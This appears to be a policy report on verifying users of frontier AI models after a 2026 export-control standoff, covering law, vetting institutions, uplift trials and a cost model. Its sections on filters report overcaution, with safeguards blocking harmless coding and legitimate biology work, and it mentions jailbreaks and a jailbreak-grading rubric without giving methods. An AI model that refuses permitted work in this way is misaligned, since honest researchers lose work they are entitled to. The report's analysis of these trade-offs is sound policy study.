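On 26 June the government began restoring access for named customers. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline.

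On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved, roughly 20 according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI was responding to a request, not a directive. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making such a process "the long-term default", saying it keeps the best tools from developers, defenders and foreign partners. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained that officials were choosing customers with "No law. No process. No oversight."

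Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks (ways around safeguards), and staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce. OpenAI released Sol more widely in July, after CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, evaluated it.

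None of Anthropic's promises concerned how it verifies customers. The company responded to the government's nationality rule with a better filter, which was the right fix for this problem because the technique would have worked just as well for an American criminal.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's first letter was an "is informed" notice, issued under a catch-all power to tell one company privately that it needs a licence, without first publishing a rule. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited two provisions. One concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, so it is an odd basis for excluding every foreigner. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

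American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. This rule would probably cover a foreign engineer at Anthropic who handles the model's parameters. It is harder to apply to a customer, who sends questions and receives answers while the parameters stay on the company's computers. According to the Harvard Law Review's analysis, this exchange probably doesn't release any technology, because the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

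The government could reply that a user who asks enough questions can obtain the model's abilities by distilling it. But the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs, even though skilled people can reverse-engineer the source code from them. Rozenshtein also considers the argument that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build a cyber weapon. This argument supports blocking those answers, but it supports banning all foreign users only if the filters don't work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

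One company challenged the directive in court on 23 June. The government withdrew the controls a week later, so the question may stay open until it issues another such order. Congress could also settle it. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January, would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet.

The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where physical chokepoints exist. That seems too pessimistic for a hosted model, because the provider's own computers are a chokepoint. Anthropic could therefore shut out the whole world in a few hours, though sorting users is much harder than blocking everyone.

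Many people use Claude through their employer's software and never log in to Anthropic. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised businesses to look for every internal tool that might pass a foreign employee's request to a restricted model. Chamberlain Hrdlicka, another law firm, pointed out that Anthropic chose not to collect users' nationality, which protected their privacy but left the company no way to block only those of certain nationalities.

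### Which laws reach the user?

Most existing and proposed AI laws regulate models, exports or computing power. Few would make a company check the person asking the questions.

| Instrument | Position in December 2026 | Does it reach a model's users? |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Commerce used them in June, then withdrew them | Yes, by nationality or by name, if remote use is an export |
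| Remote Access Security Act | The House passed it in January | Yes, for foreigners using controlled technology |
| Cloud KYC rule | Commerce proposed it in 2024; no final rule is known | Only customers who rent computing power |
| MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE AI bills | None is law | Indirectly, through conditions on a model's release |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | In force or due to start in 2027 | Only if a company promises to vet users |
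| EU AI Act | In force for the most capable models | Indirectly, since vetting is one way to comply |
| China's export controls on AI | Draft of October 2026 | Not when they use a website, app or programming interface |

The cloud proposal was the most detailed attempt to bring bank-style checks to AI. According to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024), it would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and the real owners behind them. The companies would have collected names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, and applied the same rules to resellers. When a foreign customer trained a large AI model, the cloud company would have reported the computing power, the dates and the customer's security practices. The government could then have ordered the company to close a dangerous account.

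The rule began with an order that Trump signed in January 2021, after hackers linked to Russia broke into US government networks. President Biden added the reports on AI training in October 2023, but Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The Commerce Department planned to finish the rule by the end of 2024, but no final version seems to have followed. Even a finished rule would have missed most of the misuse that Anthropic and OpenAI try to prevent, because someone who asks a model for an exploit doesn't train anything.

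*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block a dangerous model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released, which Hashim and colleagues see as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. The SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies, is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

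These powers mainly concern whether a company may release a model, not who may use it afterwards. A regulator that can withhold approval can also attach conditions to it, and an obvious one would be that the company check customers before giving them access to the most dangerous functions. Congress would do better to write this condition into law, because if a regulator negotiates it privately with each company, customers who are refused access have no published standard on which to base an appeal.

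Anthropic has also asked for legislation. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supported a government power to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company's own draft bill, which leaked in October, disappointed safety advocates. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release.

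The state laws require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In California, a developer can be fined for breaking its own plan. A company that promises in its plan to vet users must therefore do so, but the law doesn't require it to make that promise.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the most serious risks, but largely lets them choose how. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 lists limiting access to vetted users as one example. A developer might satisfy the law with customer checks, filters or both.

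China's draft export controls cover deploying restricted models overseas but not access through a website, an app or a programming interface. This is roughly where the Harvard Law Review draws the line in American law, between sending someone the technology and letting them use it.

Feldman and colleagues suggest that American agencies such as the National Institutes of Health could also make research grants conditional on universities vetting their scientists' use of biological AI tools, probably without a new law. This would reach users directly and quickly. But it would miss companies and foreign laboratories that take no federal money, and it would add work for the scientists whom universities already supervise most closely.

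### Who should do the checking?

An AI company is well placed to notice misuse because it sees how people use the model, and it can close an account immediately. But it earns money from approvals, takes the blame for bad ones and faces few consequences for wrongful refusals, so it could wrongly approve some applicants and wrongly refuse others. It also cannot search criminal records or intelligence files on its own authority.

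Professional bodies and universities can judge whether a project makes sense. A virologist will spot an implausible virology proposal sooner than an AI company's support staff would. But independent researchers, start-ups and people in countries without an equivalent body have nobody to vouch for them. A body that depends on membership fees may also be reluctant to expel members.

A shared clearing house would check each applicant once for every participating AI company, as a register of approved customers could do for DNA sellers. Small AI developers would benefit most, because they could not afford a vetting department. However, storing every applicant's documents in one place would mean that a single theft could expose them all.

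Only the state can search police and intelligence records, compel answers and prosecute people who lie, but it cannot do this for everyone. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 1% of 200 million users applied for restricted functions, officials would face two million applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export licences, processed about 30,500 applications in 2025. At that rate, it would need about 65 years to process two million.

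State vetting can also become political. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber skills, and that Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting. Bad faith is hard for outsiders to prove, but officials cannot disprove it when the process has no published standards.

The American pathogen programme divides the work in a way that seems sensible. The government sets the rules and runs the background checks, and each laboratory decides which of its staff need access. Feldman and colleagues cite it as a precedent and would reserve direct federal vetting for the riskiest biological models. The programme covers about 8,900 people, and a top tier of AI users might be about as large. Anthropic's top cyber tier already works somewhat like this, with US officials jointly reviewing each applicant,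 but the company sets the rules.

### Who keeps the list?

Somebody has to decide which capabilities need verification and revise the decision as models improve. Under the June order, the National Security Agency runs a classified test to identify the models that the voluntary scheme covers. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to do well or badly on the test, but it also stops developers and customers from seeing why a model is covered. The test also produces a list of models rather than a list of the particular tasks that matter. A public list of tasks with secret test questions would keep most of the benefit of secrecy.

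The list should also shrink as open-weight models catch up. Given their recent lag, an entry could expire after six months unless the regulator renews it. Anthropic and its partners have drafted a way to grade jailbreaks that would help with the renewals. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond existing tools?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How little effort does it take to turn into an attack?
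- How easily could someone find it?

The first question applies equally well to a listed task, and a regulator could ask it at each renewal.

### Sharing refusals without spreading mistakes

Feldman and colleagues want AI providers to share a list of people and institutions that have lost access for misuse. But a binding list makes each company's errors more serious. Suppose that five providers each wrongly ban 1% of their honest users in a year, independently of one another. A biologist who uses all five has this chance of landing on the shared list:

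P = 1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵ ≈ 4.9%

With the list, she would lose all five providers instead of, most likely, just one. The Australia Group, the export-control group for chemicals, limits this problem because its members consult each other after one refuses an export, rather than automatically refusing it too. An AI list could work the same way.

Competition law is another obstacle. Rival companies that agree not to serve someone may be organising a boycott, which is sometimes illegal under American law. A statute protects banks that share suspicions about money laundering or terrorism under set conditions, and AI companies would probably want a similar one. The June order creates a clearing house only for software flaws, and Ropes & Gray found that even this raised questions about competition and information-sharing.

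### Appeals and audits

A refused applicant needs to be able to appeal to someone outside the company who can see the evidence, which is difficult when the evidence is secret. Anthropic said that the June directive gave no specific details of the government's concern, so it could not answer the case in full. A small panel with security clearance could examine the secret evidence and order a new decision. It would have to finish within weeks, because an approval that takes a year may be for an obsolete model.

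A White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Governments could extend those audits to a sample of approvals and refusals. Auditors would look for patterns that no single appeal can reveal, such as a company refusing most applicants from one region. They should not depend on the company for their next contract, because that would give them the same reason to be lenient that a professional body has with its members.

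### Privacy and borders

Linking real names to questions creates a surveillance risk. To limit it, Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and monitoring tools that reveal as little as possible about individuals. A clearing house could go further by keeping names and conversations apart. It would hold the user's passport and send the AI company only a code and an answer, such as "approved for defensive cyber work". The company would hold the conversations but not the name. After a serious flag, investigators could link the name to the conversations, ideally with a court's permission. In an emergency they could do so without permission if a judge reviewed the decision afterwards.

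The same method could confirm someone's nationality without giving the company a copy of their passport. If it had existed in June, Anthropic could have kept Fable running for Americans. The government would also have found it easier to exclude foreigners for much longer, because the ban would have inconvenienced fewer voters.

Foreign users are the hardest group for any national scheme to treat fairly. European officials responded to the June controls by warning against discrimination. Some French AI experts had earlier feared that the cloud rule would expose trade secrets and reinforce American dominance. Allison and Triolo proposed that AI developers report to their own governments, which would then share selected information under agreed rules. Verification could work the same way. For example, a German authority could vet German scientists, and American companies could accept the result.

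Such recognition depends on trust between governments, because a state with a secret weapons programme would vouch for its own weapons scientists. The countries that trust one another's checks would probably be much the same as the members of the Australia Group. A virologist in Nigeria, which is not a member, would then need another route to access, such as sponsorship by a university in a participating country. A rule requiring universities to consider such requests would help her more than one that only allowed them to.

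## How much misuse would tiered verification prevent, and at what cost?

Nobody has measured how much misuse tiered verification prevents. On plausible assumptions, it might stop about a quarter of attempts by novices, a few per cent of those by criminal groups and almost none by states. The main unknown is how much the restricted models help an attacker. Identity checks are cheap, so most of the burden falls on honest users who wait for a decision or are wrongly refused.

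### A simple model

The share of misuse that a scheme prevents is roughly:

P = n × b × (1 − s)

Here *n* is the share of attempts that need the restricted capability to succeed, *b* is the share of those the scheme blocks, and *s* is the share of blocked attempts that succeed anyway with a substitute, such as another model. Suppose that half of all attempts need the capability, the scheme blocks 80% of those, and 60% of the blocked attempts succeed with a substitute. Then P = 0.5 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 16%. Out of 100 attempts, the provider would record 40 blocks, but 24 of the people it blocked would succeed with a substitute, much as drug producers did when they changed ingredients.

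The values in this table are also illustrative.

| Misuser | n | b | s | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 27% |
| Criminal group | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 6% |
| State programme | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6% |

Novices are easy to block, but how many of their attempts the scheme prevents depends mostly on *n*, the share that need the model. If *n* were only 20%, the scheme would prevent 9% of their attempts instead of 27%.

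For a criminal group, *s* matters most. Raising *b* from 0.6 to 0.9 would increase the share prevented from 6% to 9%, while cutting *s* from 0.8 to 0.5 would increase it to 15%. A provider can't do much about substitutes on its own, because most come from other companies.

A state has its own experts and can train its own models, so *n* is low and *s* is high. Even a perfect check would prevent only 2% of its attempts. For a qualified insider, the limiting factor is *b*, which may be close to zero even if the model helps a great deal.

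These shares also shrink over time. Open-weight models have recently taken four to eight months to catch up. Once one does, *s* might rise to 0.9 for novices too, and the scheme would then prevent about 5% of their attempts.

### Ten bad applicants in 100,000

Suppose that 100,000 people apply for access and ten of them mean harm. A check that catches 90% of malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 2% of honest ones would stop nine of the ten. It would also turn away about 2,000 honest people, so only about one in 223 refused applicants would be malicious.

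If *n* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.6, as in the first example, stopping nine applicants prevents only 1.8 attempted attacks. The scheme would then wrongly refuse about 1,100 people for each attempt it prevented.

A second review of each refusal would reduce the number of honest people wrongly refused. If reviewers cleared 90% of the honest people and mistakenly cleared 10% of the malicious ones, about 200 honest people would remain refused and the scheme would still stop eight attackers. This only works if the reviewers have new evidence, for example from a call to the applicant's employer. Reviewers who reread the same form would probably repeat many of the same mistakes.

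Monitoring after approval changes the sum more. If the entry check catches a share *c* of malicious users, and monitoring catches a share *m* of the rest before they do harm, then:

b = c + (1 − c) × m

Suppose the provider relaxes its entry check so that it catches only half of the malicious applicants but wrongly refuses just 0.2% of honest ones. The check then stops five attackers and turns away 200 honest people. If monitoring catches 80% of the remaining attackers in time, the total stopped is again nine. If monitoring also flagged 1% of honest users, reviewers would read the exchanges of about 1,000 honest people, and if they wrongly suspended one in 20 of those, another 50 would lose access. In total, about 250 honest people would be refused or suspended, compared with 2,000 refused under the stricter check.

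The exchange works better in cybersecurity than in biology, because a biology user can keep using an answer after losing the account. If *m* were only 20% in biology, *b* would fall to 60%, so access to dangerous biology needs a stricter entry check.

Monitoring can also show a provider where its filters are weak. When Anthropic disclosed its five worrying biology cases in September 2026, it also said it had strengthened its latest models' safeguards against such research (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI That Could Have Supported Biological Weapons*, 2026).

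### How much does AI help a novice in the laboratory?

To estimate *n*, researchers give some people an AI model and others only the internet, and compare how well they do. They call the difference uplift, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access. If AI multiplies the success rate by *R*, the share of successes that depended on it is:

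n = 1 − 1/R

If AI doubles the success rate, for example, half of the successes would have happened without it.

The largest public laboratory trial found little uplift from AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Their tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but involved a harmless virus of the kind used in gene therapy. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants received training only in safety and how to use AI.

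In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

Too few people finished for the main comparison to reliably detect an effect, so Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. That puts *n* at about 30%, with a range of zero to 62%.

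Part of the trial's poor result came from errors by the AI models, which have since improved. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one task. The original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, but many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 had both the right materials and the right method, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. The people who chose correctly may have been the most able, so better advice might not have helped the others as much. Still, the finding weakens the view that novices were held back only by a lack of hands-on skill. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes.

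No public trial of similar size has tested those newer models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that studies this thorough often don't fit into companies' release schedules. The results of the 2025 trial appeared six months after the laboratory work ended.

### Tests on paper, and tests of experts

AI helps novices much more when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of questions relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, which would put *n* at 76%. On three of the four sets that experts had also taken, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so people with more practice using AI might have done better.

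A correct answer from an AI model is only one step in an attack, so *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whole plans. The Amazon-led study recruited 527 people with a little scientific training to plan imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some worked without AI, some used an unreleased model from the start, and some wrote a plan without AI and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

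Gupta and colleagues counted the model's help as material only if a score rose by at least 10% of its range, the rise was statistically significant, and both new and revised plans improved. Only the radiological plans met that standard. Biology showed the least uplift, although experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of the AI-assisted biology plans. Amazon then changed the model, and in a repeat test it no longer exceeded the limits for radiological plans. Amazon was testing its own product, but the blind grading and the limits set in advance make the result more credible.

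Experts may gain more than novices. Anthropic tested 33 biologists with PhD-level training on planning for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI earned an average of 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet, though no plan was fully workable. By the same formula, *n* would be about 42%, but marks on a plan don't measure success in an attack. No public laboratory trial seems to have compared experts with and without AI. This gap matters because experts are also the people most likely to pass a customer check.

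### Cyber attacks

The evidence on people is much thinner in cybersecurity. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one beginner for almost a year. The beginner used AI tools to attempt a hacking contest that 29 people had entered the year before. Because the study had one main participant, its results cannot separate the AI's help from that person's talent or months of practice.

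In this field, a model can carry out much of an attack itself, so comparing models on the same task may be more useful than comparing people. In the government test on the Chrome browser, for example, the best closed models could take full control and the open-weight Kimi K3 could not. For an attacker without that skill, *n* would be high and *s* low. But people who used Claude for espionage and data theft in 2026 managed with ordinary models, so *n* for Mythos was close to zero in those attacks, a difference that a single estimate for "cyber" would hide.

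### From test results to expected deaths

A success rate in a laboratory does not show how many attacks to expect. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, proposes a way to convert one into the other. The report, published by the research organisation GovAI, considers a lone attacker or very small group trying to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. It combines six estimates:

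- how many people there are with a given level of training
- what share of them could make the virus in a laboratory
- what share the authorities or other obstacles would still stop
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to become an epidemic
- how many people an epidemic would kill

Righetti makes the first four estimates separately for biologists with laboratory PhDs, other science and engineering graduates, and everyone else. AI mainly changes the second. Suppose that a trial showed AI raising the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza from about 1% to 11%, and that AI also helped people write satisfactory attack plans. Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The death figures are averages over many possible years, nearly all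 of which would have no such epidemic.

Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model. Their median estimates were somewhat lower, at 8,000 expected deaths with AI. Righetti's own 90% range with AI is very wide, from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths, largely because nobody knows how many people would try.

If Righetti's central estimate is right, 85% of the risk in a world with such an AI would depend on the AI, so *n* would be 0.85. A scheme with the earlier values for *b* and *s* would remove 32% of the added risk, preventing about 3,800 expected deaths a year. With the reviewers' figures, it would prevent about 1,900. These benefits could justify a lot of inconvenience for biologists.

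However, the benefits depend on AI reaching the threshold, and the 2025 trial did not find that it had. The AI group finished the sequence slightly less often than the internet group, but an increase of ten points was just within the margin of error, so the trial doesn't rule out the danger. Repeating the trial with current models would do more to settle the value of biology restrictions than further argument about the likely number of terrorists.

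### What honest users have lost

Filters have probably disrupted biologists' work the most so far. Fable 5's filters triggered in under 5% of sessions at launch, but a low average is possible even if a few people are interrupted constantly. If 4% of users were biologists, and the filters interrupted all of their sessions and 1% of everyone else's, the average would still be just under 5%.

Anthropic has since loosened these filters, but Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that they still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, which vaccine and drug developers need. When Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted one-year subscriptions, it limited biologists and chemists to the weaker Opus models, while physicists could use the better model for physics.

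Anthropic reports that newer cybersecurity filters block 60% fewer harmless requests. Part of that reduction came from a rule change that lets the public use Fable to look for software flaws. We also can't tell from a percentage cut how many harmless requests the filters still block.

OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. Its special access programme for life scientists helps only those at selected institutions. Anthropic's free plan requires a lead researcher at a university or non-profit. Independent scientists can apply for credits to use Claude more, but the credits do not relax the filters. Small companies face a similar problem when a programme requires years of records or a compliance office.

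Scientists in countries that a company does not serve cannot apply, so their false refusal rate is 100%. Some buy access from resellers anyway, so the ban most harms those who obey it.

Verification also delays applicants, as the American pathogen rules delayed laboratories. Anthropic has target times for some of its cyber tiers, but neither it nor OpenAI seems to publish how long applicants actually wait.

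The next table shows the costs for the example of 100,000 applicants under the stricter check. The identity check costs $2 per applicant, the upper limit of Wybitul's estimate. The other costs are illustrative.

| Cost | Assumption | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | $2 for each applicant | $0.2 million |
| Staff review | Half an hour each, at $100 an hour | $5 million |
| Waiting | $500 of lost work for each honest person approved | $49 million |
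| Wrongful refusals | $10,000 for each honest person refused | $20 million |

The total cost is about $74 million, or $41 million for each of the 1.8 attempts prevented. That would be too much to pay to prevent ordinary online fraud, but well worth paying to prevent an epidemic. Halving the wait would save more than eliminating every wrongful refusal, and the identity check adds little to the total.

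The table leaves out privacy. A provider that retains data may hold unpublished research, details of a new drug or a list of unrepaired flaws in a client's network. Even if the provider never misuses this material, a thief or a court order could expose it. Deleting exchanges after 30 days limits how much is at risk at any one time, but also how far back investigators can look. Some hospitals and law firms may decide they can't accept any retention, and a count of refusals won't include them.

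### What defenders gain

Restricted access also lets approved users do useful work, which the prevention formula leaves out. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that models of this class have helped defenders secure critical software and sped up the development of new treatments.

The number of flaws found is a poor measure of the benefit to security. A flaw stops being dangerous only when someone repairs it and users install the repair, and attackers would never have used most flaws anyway. Suppose approved defenders find 1,000 flaws, owners repair half before attackers discover them, and attackers would have used 2% of the repaired flaws. The programme then prevents attacks through ten flaws. If owners repair only a tenth in time, it prevents attacks through two. A provider could therefore do more good by paying for repairs than by approving more people to search.

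The benefit of verification depends on what the company would have done without it. If it would have kept the model to itself, the checks made all of this work possible. If it would have released the model to everyone, the checks kept out some attackers but also some defenders, and the flaws those defenders would have found count against the checks. OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in the spring of 2026 partly because they had different alternatives in mind.

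### What companies would have to publish

Most of the numbers in this model are guesses because providers publish few of the figures that would replace them.

| Unknown | Data that would help |
|---|---|
| Need for the model (*n*) | Trials with novices and experts, comparing the restricted model with the internet alone |
| Share blocked (*b*) | Results of undercover applications; confirmed misuse by approved users and how long it took to notice |
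| Substitutes (*s*) | The same trials with the best open-weight model |
| Wrongful refusals | Refusals and successful appeals, by country, profession and size of organisation |
| Waiting | The typical wait and the longest 10% of waits |
| Filter errors | The share of harmless requests blocked in each profession |
| Benefit to defenders | Flaws found, reported and repaired, with the time each repair took |

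One trial could estimate both *n* and *s*. Suppose 10% of people succeed at a task with the restricted model, 8% with the best open-weight model and 5% with only the internet. Half of the successes with the restricted model depended on AI, so *n* is 0.5. The open-weight model supplies three of the five percentage points that the restricted model adds, so *s* is 0.6. If the scheme blocks 80% of attackers, it prevents 16% of successful attacks.

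Wrongful refusals are harder to measure, because a provider never sees how a refused applicant would have behaved. The provider could approve a random sample of borderline applicants for a lower tier, monitor them closely and count how many misuse their access. If almost none do, it could safely relax its standard. This experiment would be too risky in the most dangerous tier, so the provider would have to rely on appeals and undercover applications there.

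Publishing exactly which requests trigger a review would help people avoid one, and a few of these figures might reveal too much about a small programme. Outside auditors could see those figures in confidence. But publishing waiting times and the total numbers of applications, refusals and repairs would barely help attackers, and the companies already have the records.
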